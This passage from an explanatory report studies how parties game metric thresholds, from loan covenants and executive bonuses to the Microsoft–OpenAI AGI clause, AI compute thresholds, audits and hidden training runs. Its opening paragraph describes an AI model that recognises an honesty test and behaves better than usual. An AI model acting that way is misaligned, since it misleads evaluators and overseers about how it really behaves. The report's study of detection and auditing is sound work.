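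Honesty tests have the opposite weakness, since a model that recognises MASK could behave better than usual and lower its dishonesty rate. xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised a test. In xAI's automated audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned being in a test in 9 per cent of cases, and xAI acknowledged that a model could also notice without mentioning it. Training on correct demonstrations would not help, because it would teach the model to answer honestly on the test without revealing how it behaves elsewhere. The tester has to make the test harder to tell apart from ordinary use, and xAI reported revising its audits for that reason.

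## Contract triggers

When a metric in a contract crosses a threshold, one party usually loses money or rights to the other, so each has a reason to check the other's figures. By contrast, no other company lost money when xAI released a model that exceeded xAI's own honesty limit. Outsiders are less able to check a contract's figures because the terms are often private, the parties can change them whenever both agree, and there may be only one such contract, with the metric measured only once.

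### Loans, bonuses and company sales

Finance researchers work around small samples by pooling many contracts. Bank loans often include covenants, which are the borrower's promises to keep certain financial measures within limits, such as keeping debt at or below four times EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation). The limits differ from loan to loan, so researchers calculate each borrower's slack, the distance between its figure and its limit, and plot every borrower's slack on one histogram with the limit at zero.

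Lenders rarely demand early repayment when a borrower breaks a covenant, but the violation can still have serious consequences for the borrower. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that straight after a violation, listed US companies replaced their chief executives more often, made fewer acquisitions, invested less and sharply reduced their debt. Some would have made these changes anyway, since companies that break covenants are often doing badly. Nini and colleagues concluded that creditors help to govern such companies well before any missed payment.

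Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, used Dealscan, a database with detailed covenant records for private loans, to look for borrowers trying to avoid covenant violations. They found unusually few borrowers just in breach of a limit and unusually many just inside it. Lenders had set the limits tightly, as "trip wires", so violations were fairly common and did not always mean that the borrower was in trouble.

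Twenty years later, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the study in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* and got the same result. They then varied the width of the histogram bars, the calculation of slack and the statistical test. The result mostly held, though it was sensitive to bar width. It also held for 2000 to 2019. It did not hold for the most common type of covenant.

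Measurement error could explain that exception, because a loan contract often has its own definition of earnings. Suppose a borrower owes $396 million and its published accounts imply an EBITDA of $98 million. Its debt-to-EBITDA ratio is 4.04, just over a limit of 4. If the contract lets the borrower add back $3 million of one-off restructuring costs, the ratio under the contract is 3.92. A researcher working from the published accounts would wrongly record this borrower as over the limit. Dyreng, Vashishtha and Weber (2019), in *Direct Evidence on the Informational Properties of Earnings in Loan Contracts*, avoided the problem by studying only firms that disclose the earnings figure used to test their covenants.

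Executive bonuses reward results above a threshold. In *Compensation goals and firm performance*, Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017) compared companies' results with the goals in a large set of executive pay contracts. Many more companies narrowly beat a goal than narrowly missed it. The imbalance was greatest for earnings goals, for bonuses that depended on a single goal, and where pay rose more steeply below the goal than above it.

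Boards may choose goals that they expect executives to reach, which would put most results above the goal but would not make the number of results jump right at it. An earlier version of the study, by Bennett and colleagues (2015), shows some of the methods executives may have used. Companies just above a goal for earnings per share had spent less on research and development, which is a change in operations. They also had unusually high accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting estimates instead of cash. The researchers found no evidence of fraud.

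When a bonus depends on how a company performs relative to its rivals, the distribution of results is smooth around the goal. Executives don't know their rivals' results until the period is over, so they can't aim just above the goal. This makes it more likely that the jump at ordinary goals comes from executives steering results towards a number they know.

The party that controls a metric may want it to miss the threshold. In an earn-out, the buyer of a company promises the seller a further payment if the business later reaches a target. Suppose the buyer of an AI start-up will owe another $20 million if revenue reaches $50 million within two years. If the buyer runs the business, it can postpone a launch or give the product away as part of a larger package, and revenue may stop at $49 million. If the founders still run it, they might offer discounts to bring next year's orders forward.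 A researcher who pooled buyer-run and founder-run earn-outs could miss both responses, because one adds cases below the target and the other adds them above it.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and artificial general intelligence

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). The companies changed the trigger several times.

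| Terms | Trigger | Who decided | What Microsoft stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its licence to that system |
| 2023, as reported | Also, a system capable of earning investors their maximum profits | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approved | Its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | AGI, under an unpublished definition | OpenAI declared it and an expert panel verified it | Exclusivity, research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
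| April 2026 | For the revenue share, a date and a cap on total payments | Nobody needs to judge the technology | Further payments |

When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI stated that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2024) reported, so OpenAI itself would determine when it was released from its obligations.

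This trigger had no running variable. The definition doesn't list the kinds of work or specify how to compare a system's performance with a person's. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft accepted it because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so that would have stretched the definition badly. But the account of this discussion is second-hand, and OpenAI did not make the declaration.

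The 2023 agreement added a second test, "sufficient AGI", which, unlike the first, included a sum of money. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits to which investors were entitled. Microsoft's entitlement was $92 billion at the time. The Information reported that the total for the earliest investors was about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

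According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to generate the returns to meet this test, but according to the later account they only had to be capable of generating them. Actual profits appear in a company's books, and OpenAI, which was losing money, did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If capability was enough, the board could have relied on a forecast rather than actual profits.

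A small change in assumptions can push a forecast across a threshold. Suppose a new system would make a profit of $5 billion in its first year. If profits then grow by 15 per cent a year, they total $101.5 billion over ten years. At 14 per cent, they total $96.7 billion. Nobody could show in advance that 15 per cent was wrong. Microsoft's right to approve the method was therefore valuable, because it let the company object to the assumptions before anyone calculated a result.

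### The expert panel and the compute limits

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. Verification would end the revenue share. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it had much less to lose from an AGI declaration than before. Nolan (2025) wrote in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions.

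The two companies' interests were partly aligned, because Microsoft also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI. If verification saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would lose that $1 billion, but its stake would gain about $270 million in value. Its net loss, ignoring tax, would be about $730 million.

As TechRadar pointed out, OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had built AGI. But the companies did not announce who would appoint the experts, what evidence they would see or which tests they would apply. The published terms also gave the panel a role only after OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel could stop a premature declaration but offered no obvious remedy if OpenAI had built AGI and not declared it.

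OpenAI had one possible reason not to declare AGI. Under the same agreement, Microsoft could pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, its models were subject to compute thresholds. A declaration would apparently have removed those thresholds. OpenAI would have had to weigh the payments it could stop against the competition it might face from Microsoft.

Microsoft did not publish the compute thresholds. It described them as significantly larger than "the size of systems used to train leading models today", which could mean the size of the computing cluster or the total training compute. Running 50,000 chips for 20 days can use the same total compute as running 10,000 for 100 days, but a limit on cluster size could allow the slower run and forbid the faster one. Microsoft would benefit from a low compute count and OpenAI from a high one, so a dispute over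 distillation or synthetic data, like those that arise under the AI Act, would have had a well-informed party on each side.

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they did not include the definition (OpenAI, 2026). The companies changed the agreement again two months later.

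### What applies now

Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI can no longer end them. Microsoft has stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider.

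The announcement does not mention the expert panel, the research rights or the compute thresholds. Willison took the new wording to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The technology news site GeekWire likewise reported that the companies had removed a clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

The cap and the end date are still thresholds, but the parties can measure both. GeekWire, citing The Information, put the cap at $38 billion. At an assumed rate of 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. The cap is a kink, because the rate on further revenue falls to zero but OpenAI gets no refund of earlier payments. If payments are still below the cap in late 2030, the end date may matter more. At that rate, moving $1 billion of sales from December to January would save OpenAI $200 million. Microsoft would then want to know whether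 customers had asked for the later contracts.

Another trigger in OpenAI's financing is a warrant held by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in October 2025, which implies a total value of $500 billion. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than about $5 trillion to meet the condition.

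If the share price passes this level, the Foundation receives extra shares and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. The Foundation also appoints the company's directors, so it has influence over the business whose share price decides the payment. However, the number of extra shares grows with the distance above the trigger price, so the threshold is a kink, and a price barely above it would bring the Foundation little.

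### Checking a single contract

The parties to a single contract can often settle whether a number is right without proving why it was wrong. For example, a customer may be owed a refund if an AI system resolves less than 80 per cent of queries in a month. If the true result was 77 per cent but the supplier reported a higher one, the customer doesn't have to show that the supplier cheated, because an honest mistake would lead to the same refund.

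Agreeing on a method of calculation in advance prevents many disputes. Suppose the system receives 10,000 queries and resolves 7,900 of them, or 79 per cent. In another 200, the user left without replying. If the supplier excludes those 200, the share becomes 7,900 out of 9,800, or 80.6 per cent, and no refund is due. Both figures are accurate, so only the contract's terms can determine which one applies. Inspection alone would not settle this, just as it did not settle the headcount in the French profit-sharing case.

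Once the method is fixed, the customer needs access to the underlying records as well as the monthly total. It could take a random sample of 400 queries that the supplier marked as resolved and check whether the users came back with the same problem. If they did in 20 cases, about 5 per cent of the queries marked as resolved were not, and the estimated share resolved falls from 80.6 to about 76.6 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the share is between roughly 75 and 78 per cent, which is still below the threshold. A sample of this size can therefore settle a case that no density test could address.

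A contract that runs for years also produces a small series of results. Suppose 11 monthly results fall within one percentage point of the limit, and 10 of them are on the supplier's side. If each month was independent and equally likely to go either way, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The supplier may have changed how it counts, but it may also have put more staff on the service whenever a month was going badly, which is the kind of effort the customer was paying for.

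Some triggers require judgement, so the parties may need an independent decision-maker to determine whether those triggers have been met, as Microsoft and OpenAI decided in 2025. The decision-maker is more useful if both parties have a say in the appointment and either can ask for a decision. It also needs its own access to records, because a panel that saw only the tests OpenAI chose to submit would have the same difficulty as readers of a model card.

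Figures that a company reports elsewhere provide a further check. According to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal, Microsoft's annual filing lists $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to 30 June 2026. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at that date. Microsoft prepared these figures for its investors, under accounting rules that OpenAI does not control, so a large discrepancy with OpenAI's own records would need an explanation.

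An outsider can't infer much about OpenAI's revenue from the $24.1 billion, however, because it combines the revenue share with other business between the two companies. At the assumed rate of a fifth, OpenAI's revenue would be about $120 billion if the whole amount were revenue share, so an outsider can conclude only that it was no more than that. Microsoft knows how much of the total is revenue share, and can compare those payments with OpenAI's sales if the contract gives it access to the sales figures.

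## Telling manipulation from innocent causes

Someone who finds a cluster of AI models just below a legal threshold has to work out whether the threshold caused it, because developers' ordinary habits or the way people collect the data can produce the same pattern. By contrast, a customer can win a refund without proving why the supplier's figure was wrong.

### Clusters that nobody arranged

Rounding is the simplest innocent cause. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP puts Inflection-2, a language model from the start-up Inflection, exactly on the European threshold. Inflection published that figure in November 2023, weeks before European negotiators settled the AI Act. Its next model, Inflection-2.5, has the same entry for a different reason. Inflection reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 0.84 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI entered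 1.0 × 10^25 because it assumed that a better model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor. Nothing suggests that the law influenced either figure. If rounding explains a cluster, similar clusters should appear at round values that trigger no duty, and most entries should be exactly on the round value, with few at 0.95 or 0.98 of it.

Computing budgets also come in standard sizes. Several developers that each rent 10,000 chips of the same type for four weeks could all end up near 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the legal threshold of 10^25. When they switch to chips that are twice as fast, the same lease will give them about 1.9 × 10^25. If they were limiting their computing because of the law, their totals would stay just below 10^25 after the switch.

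More efficient training is harder to distinguish from gaming. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes that researchers have reasons other than avoiding a threshold to reduce the compute they need. A better training method should reduce compute for runs of every size, including those planned at a third of the threshold or three times it, and should leave no gap in the distribution just above the threshold. Anthropic's remark that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP fits that pattern. Better training methods would be a less plausible explanation if a developer reduced compute only for runs planned slightly above the threshold.

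Sometimes models cluster near a threshold because regulators set it close to the compute that existing models already used. In 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed setting an initial threshold at the compute used for current models such as GPT-4. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the European threshold of 10^25 was at the lower edge of that group. A developer can't have responded to a threshold that nobody had yet proposed, so the researcher can remove the models that predate the proposal. If the cluster then disappears, the threshold did not cause it.

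Selective disclosure can create a gap above a threshold without any change in training. If developers publish compute figures mainly when they are well below the threshold, there will be fewer published figures above it. A complete list should include the missing models, but nobody outside the companies has one. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP but could give figures for only 25 of them, nine of which were between 1 and 2 × 10^25. It believed another 22 models were below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. If half of those 22 were actually in that range, the number there would rise from nine to 20.

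### A threshold that moved

A 2008 change to a Chinese tax break gave economists an unusually good chance to rule out such causes, and *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies the results. Before the reform, a firm that spent more than 5 per cent of its revenue on research and development, and met some looser conditions, could pay 15 per cent corporate tax instead of 33. The reform cut the ordinary rate to 25 per cent and replaced the single threshold with 6 per cent for small firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized firms and 3 per cent for large ones.

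The clusters moved with the thresholds. In 2006 and 2007, firms clustered at 5 per cent, with no significant spikes at 3, 4 or 6. By 2011, small firms clustered at 6 per cent, medium-sized firms at 4 and large firms at 3, and no group clustered at another group's threshold. Each group's threshold thus served as a placebo test for the others. If managers simply liked round percentages, every group would have clustered at all of these values.

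Foreign-owned firms provide a further comparison because they already paid between 15 and 24 per cent before 2008, so the tax break offered them little. The large ones showed no clear bunching then. After the reform abolished foreign-owned firms' special rates, bunching appeared at 3 per cent. The pre-reform figures come from a different source, a survey weighted towards medium and large firms, but a change of source could hardly have moved each group to its own new threshold.

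Even this design shows only that the tax break caused the clusters. To learn what firms had done, Chen and colleagues examined the firms' other administrative costs. These fell sharply as a share of sales right at each threshold, which suggests that firms had relabelled office salaries or travel as research. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase in reported research to relabelling, or 37 per cent by another method, but acknowledged that some firms may have shifted real resources or begun to count research they had previously missed. Most of the response was real spending, which the government wanted.

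The same test may become possible for AI, because the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold. A researcher could record the distribution of training compute now and, after a change, check whether any cluster moved to the new threshold. The "before" period should end when the change becomes public, not when it takes effect, because companies may adjust early. Miglino and Roma, in *The Costs of Firm Growth*, found that Italian businesses were already clustering near €85,000 of revenue in 2022, a year before the limit for a flat-rate tax rose from €65,000 to that level.

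Comparisons with exempt firms also need care, because a threshold can affect firms far from it. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* found that a payroll tax notch reduced the number of firms above it by 18 per cent. The notch acted as a barrier to growth, and its effects far from the threshold biased the usual comparison of changes in affected and unaffected firms. Similarly, a start-up that plans to grow past $500 million in revenue may prepare for California's heavier duties years early, which would make it a poor example of an exempt developer.

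### Testing many thresholds

Miglino and Roma tested which of Italy's many size rules firms avoid by measuring bunching at every multiple of €5,000 in revenue from €10,000 to €9 million. Almost none of these roughly 1,800 values had any legal meaning. The €65,000 limit produced more bunching than 99.9 per cent of the others. The histogram also showed a visible cluster at €4 million, where a company must appoint a board of statutory auditors. That cluster was larger than only 70 per cent of the others, so revenue alone gave little reason to think that firms were avoiding the rule. The same rule also applies at €4 million in total assets, where the cluster was larger than 99.8 per cent of the others.

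AI researchers could try placebo thresholds such as 2 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They would have to check that no regulation or contract already uses these values, since Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* notes that some regulatory frameworks use 10^23. To reach the usual 5 per cent significance level, they would also need at least 19 placebos, each with enough models around it to measure clustering. With 19 placebos, chance alone would give the real threshold the largest cluster one time in 20.

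Testing many real thresholds creates false alarms. If nobody is gaming anything, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Trying four windows around each of five thresholds also makes 20 tests, but these overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower. The standard remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each of the 20 must reach 0.25 per cent. With 10 models in the window, nine below the line would then no longer be significant, and all 10 would have to be below it.

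### A test for California's threshold

A simple before-and-after comparison won't work at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level, Grok-3, to February 2025. By then the figure had been public for more than a year, in the federal executive order and in California's vetoed bill, so there is no earlier period when developers could easily have crossed the threshold but had no reason to consider it.

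Comparing developers is more promising. A large developer with no model above SB 53's threshold has the most to lose by crossing it, while one that already has such a model, or has revenue below $500 million, has much less to lose. If standard clusters, round budgets or better training methods cause runs to bunch below 10^26, they should affect both groups. But a comparison of final totals would need about 90 runs in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 70 per cent in the share below the threshold. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that fewer models than that will be above the threshold worldwide at the end of 2028.

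With the developers' plans, a regulator could run the test on far fewer runs, because the plans show how large each run was originally meant to be. Suppose it finds 24 runs that were first planned at between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, 12 in each group. Nine of the 12 runs in the group with more to lose finished below the threshold, compared with three of the 12 in the other group. If the two groups were equally likely to cut back, a difference at least this large in that direction would arise by chance only 2 per cent of the time.

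| Data | Use in the test | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute on a fixed date, such as the day the developer reserved its chips | Shows the size of the run before any cut | Developer, sometimes the cloud provider |
| Final compute, itemised by training stage | Separates a smaller run from a different count | Developer |
| Revenue including affiliates, and earlier models above the line | Sorts developers into the two groups | Developer, partly public |
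| Runs that finished below the line or that the developer cancelled | Prevents selective disclosure | Developer, with no general duty to report them |

The last row gives the main obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on companies to manage risk and disclose evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. A developer that stays below the threshold discloses almost nothing those bodies could check.

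Developers who knew that a regulator would read their plans could also game the test by writing 0.99 × 10^26 in them from the start. A signed lease for chips is better evidence than a planning document, because a company has to pay for the chips it reserves.

### From a cluster to one developer

In the worked example of the bunching estimator, 36 runs used between 0.89 and 1.00 × 10^26 FLOP, where 20 would have been without the law. The excess is 16 runs, so a run chosen at random from the 36 is there because of the threshold with a probability of

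16 / 36 ≈ 44 per cent.

The run is slightly more likely than not to have been there anyway. The 44 per cent also depends on the estimate of 20. If the true figure were between 16 and 24, the probability would be between 33 and 56 per cent.

A run that is there because of the threshold is not necessarily improper either. Suppose the 16 excess runs came from 10 developers that trained smaller models, five that chose a lawful but favourable way of counting, and one that lied. A run chosen at random from all 36 would then have about a 3 per cent chance of involving a lie. A newspaper that accused all 36 developers of misreporting would be wrong about 35 of them, even though the statistical evidence of bunching was sound.

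Evidence about a particular developer can change these odds considerably. Suppose that eight of the 16 excess runs had a sudden cut in their last two weeks, compared with two of the 20 ordinary ones. There is then an 80 per cent probability that a run with such a cut is there because of the threshold. The cut is strong evidence of motive but not of dishonesty, since shortening a run is a real response to the threshold.

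False accusations would also leave researchers with less data. If a developer volunteers a figure of 0.97 × 10^26 and comes under public suspicion, others will stop publishing theirs. Companies that had complied by training smaller models would gain nothing by disclosing it.

A confidential audit needs much less evidence than an accusation. If a hypothetical audit costs $100,000 and uncovering a false report is worth $5 million to the public, the audit is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding one exceeds 2 per cent. The 3 per cent in the earlier example would therefore justify asking for records, but it is far too weak to justify a penalty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends the same sequence for export controls, with a follow-up investigation when there is reason to suspect a violation and enforcement only after investigators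 confirm it.

### Records an auditor can compare

Suppose a developer reports 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the European threshold, and a statistical flag leads to an audit. The cloud company billed for 10 million hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. At peak speed, those chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the reported figure implies that they averaged 27 per cent of their peak. The training logs show 40 per cent during the main run. At that rate, the chips would have performed 1.44 × 10^25 operations in the billed hours. The reported figure would account for only 6.7 million chip-hours, and the auditor can ask what the chips were doing in the other 3.3 million.

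The gap may have a harmless cause. The chips may have been idle, or used to answer customers' queries or train another model. They may also have run failed versions of this model, and whether those count depends on the legal definition. Recalculation to save memory could also explain part of the gap, but usually an amount no more than a third of the reported total. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data-centre operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That gap is half the declared total, so an auditor who found it should look for a cause beyond recalculation.

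Billed hours give only an upper limit on a customer's total FLOP, although the know-your-customer proposal of 2023 assumed that cloud companies could easily work out the total from them. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a chip's utilisation can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, and that even physical measurements don't reveal its rate of computation in any simple way. Bills are most useful when the upper limit is below the threshold, because that clears the developer at once.

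Proving that no large run took place is a bigger task, since the developer has to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method in which the developer shows that none of its recorded workloads contributed to a run above the threshold, and that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centres, which leaves no room for a hidden run.

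Electricity use provides a check that does not depend on the developer's own logs. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts, a declared 10 million chip-hours should use about 13 gigawatt-hours. A utility bill for 20 gigawatt-hours would suggest that more chips were running than declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the current flowing into a chip to identify the kind of work it was doing. Kimpson built a detector using current readings from chips that were idling or answering queries, then tested it on training, including training disguised in five ways. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training and caught all 188 attempts to hide training between ordinary queries, typically within three seconds.

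The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip raised false alarms that often, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. An auditor would have to look for patterns across many chips and ignore single alarms. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording what permitted work looks like. It detects training but doesn't measure how many operations the training used, so it could expose a hidden run but could not distinguish 0.96 × 10^25 operations from 1.04 × 10^25.

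Physical inspections can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly helped smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the inspectors saw non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment runs.

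### Verified compute disclosures

In November 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project, which wants AI companies to slow down, proposed making this kind of record-keeping routine. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argued that companies should regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers. An auditor would check that the compute it can see is divided as reported, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland expressed medium confidence in the arguments.

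*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out the steps a week later. The company logs every job its chips do, with the chip type, the hours, the person or account responsible and, for research, the code and data. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. It then publishes each category's share of computing, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of its error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not adding to capabilities. A third-party auditor verifies the result. Dean and Larsen suggest that the company start by writing the disclosure into its SB 53 framework, so that California's penalties for breaking the framework would apply.

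The log would be more useful than the published shares for checking a compute threshold. It links research jobs to the jobs that started them, so an auditor could add up all the compute that went into one model, including compute for experiments and synthetic data. The auditor could then calculate the total under the European, Californian or any other legal definition and see which items the developer had left out.

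Dean and Larsen estimate that the error could be limited to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. That figure assumes auditing measures beyond the basic steps, which they consider too weak to verify a slowdown. It also requires auditors to deal with two of their main worries: compute used outside a company's own logged systems, and capabilities research filed under another heading. Either can happen without an outright lie. To check for unlogged compute, an auditor could compare a company's declared total with outside estimates, such as those for five leading developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). When Larsen and Dean reposted the proposal on the project's blog, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

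An error of 6 per cent would matter little in judging how a company divides its compute, but it is large compared with a legal threshold. A company that runs 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 for a year, at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If the 6 per cent refers to the company's total compute, it is about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, which is more than seven times the European threshold and about three-quarters of California's. An auditor could confirm the published shares to within that margin and still miss a training run large enough to fall under the European rules.

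## Designing thresholds that are harder to game

An audit with an error of 6 per cent can miss a whole training run, so lawmakers can't rely on audits alone. They can also design a threshold so that a developer gains less by landing on one side of it. Every remedy has drawbacks, and some only lead developers to game a different number.

### Gradual duties

In the earlier worked example, duties costing $5 million began at 10^26 FLOP, and developers whose ideal runs were up to 25 per cent above that line gained by stopping at it. Lawmakers could instead phase in the same duties in five $1 million steps, at 1.00, 1.25, 1.50, 1.75 and 2.00 × 10^26 FLOP. Or they could raise the cost evenly, from nothing at 10^26 to $5 million at 2 × 10^26. The table uses the same assumption as before about what a developer loses by training a smaller model.

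| Schedule | Net gain from stopping at 10^26, for a run planned 2% above it | Largest plan that a developer would cut all the way to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of $5 million | $4.96 million | 25% above |
| Five steps of $1 million | $0.96 million | 10.5% above |
| Even rise to $5 million | $0.06 million | 2.5% above |

Gradual duties don't reduce the total amount of trimming in this example if planned runs are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Under the single jump, developers in a band 0.224 wide cut their runs by an average of 0.112, which totals 0.025 (0.224 × 0.112). With five steps, developers in five bands, each 0.1 wide, cut their runs by an average of 0.05, which also totals 0.025 (5 × 0.1 × 0.05). The even rise gives the same total because every developer between 1 and 2 × 10^26 trims by a few per cent.

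The even rise reduces the reward for a small move. A developer 2 per cent above the threshold that finds a more favourable way to count saves $5 million under the single jump but only $100,000 under the even rise. If lawyers and engineers charge $200,000 to justify the new count, it costs more than it saves under the even rise. Developers would also stop making real cuts to their runs under the even rise if replanning a run cost more than about $240,000.

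Many duties, such as publishing a safety framework, can't be scaled this way, although a regulator could scale its fees or the number of days auditors spend on site. Gradual duties also require more precise measurement. When duties rise evenly between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations, each percentage point in that range costs the developer money, and someone has to check it. With a single threshold, a rough count is enough for a developer at 3 × 10^26.

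Lawmakers have mostly chosen two steps. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a US House draft, the GAAIA, with one category for frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and another for those above $500 million. Two steps help little if nearly all the cost is in the upper one. In the compute example, splitting the $5 million into $1 million and $4 million would narrow the range of plans affected by the larger jump only from 25 to 22 per cent.

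### A margin for error

A guard band is a safety margin between the legal limit and the measured value needed to pass. It determines whether the developer or the public bears the risk of measurement error. For example, xAI's former limit was one lie in two. If this is measured with 1,000 questions and any score below 0.50 passes, a model with a true rate of 0.51 passes about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true rate of 0.49 fails about as often. Requiring a score of 0.474 or less cuts the first model's chance of passing to about 1 per cent, but the second model, which meets the legal limit, then fails 84 per cent of the time. If a regulator instead had to prove a breach, and could act only on a score of 0.526 or more, the first model would escape action 84 per cent of the time and the second would wrongly face it about 1 per cent of the time, so the public would bear most of the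 risk.

The developer can shrink the band by measuring more precisely. With 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, the highest passing score rises from 0.474 to 0.487. The developer usually controls how precisely the score is measured, which is a good reason to make it bear the measurement error.

The 30 per cent tolerance in the European guidelines on training compute favours a provider just over the line. With a guard band of the same size, an estimate would instead count as below 10^25 FLOP only if it were under 0.77 × 10^25. A provider whose records were accurate to 5 per cent could go up to 0.95 × 10^25. Duties would still jump, however, and developers would aim for the new figure instead of the old one.

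### "Any of these" and "all of these"

Duties are harder to avoid when they apply to developers above any one of several thresholds, because a developer must pay to get below all of them. If the duties apply only to developers above every threshold, it can get below whichever one costs least. Suppose complying with the duties costs $5 million, getting below a compute threshold costs $8 million, and getting below a revenue threshold costs $2 million. If the duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, the developer will hold down its revenue and save $3 million. If they apply to developers above either one, avoiding them would cost $10 million, so the developer will comply. The 2022 chip controls applied only to chips above all of their thresholds, so Nvidia needed to slow only the connection between its chips.

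An "any of these" rule also has a drawback, because it covers more harmless cases. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue and a small model for forecasting sales would be above the revenue threshold. The same trade-off applies to safety tests. Suppose three independent tests each flag 80 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If one flag triggers safeguards, the tests catch 99 per cent of dangerous models, and a developer that wanted to hide an ability would have to suppress all three results. But 14 per cent of harmless models would also trigger safeguards. If all three flags are required, hardly any harmless models trigger safeguards, but the tests catch only 51 per cent of dangerous ones, and a developer can avoid safeguards by spoiling one test.

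For approvals the incentives are reversed. A developer that has to pass only one of three tests will pick the easiest, and requiring it to pass all three prevents that.

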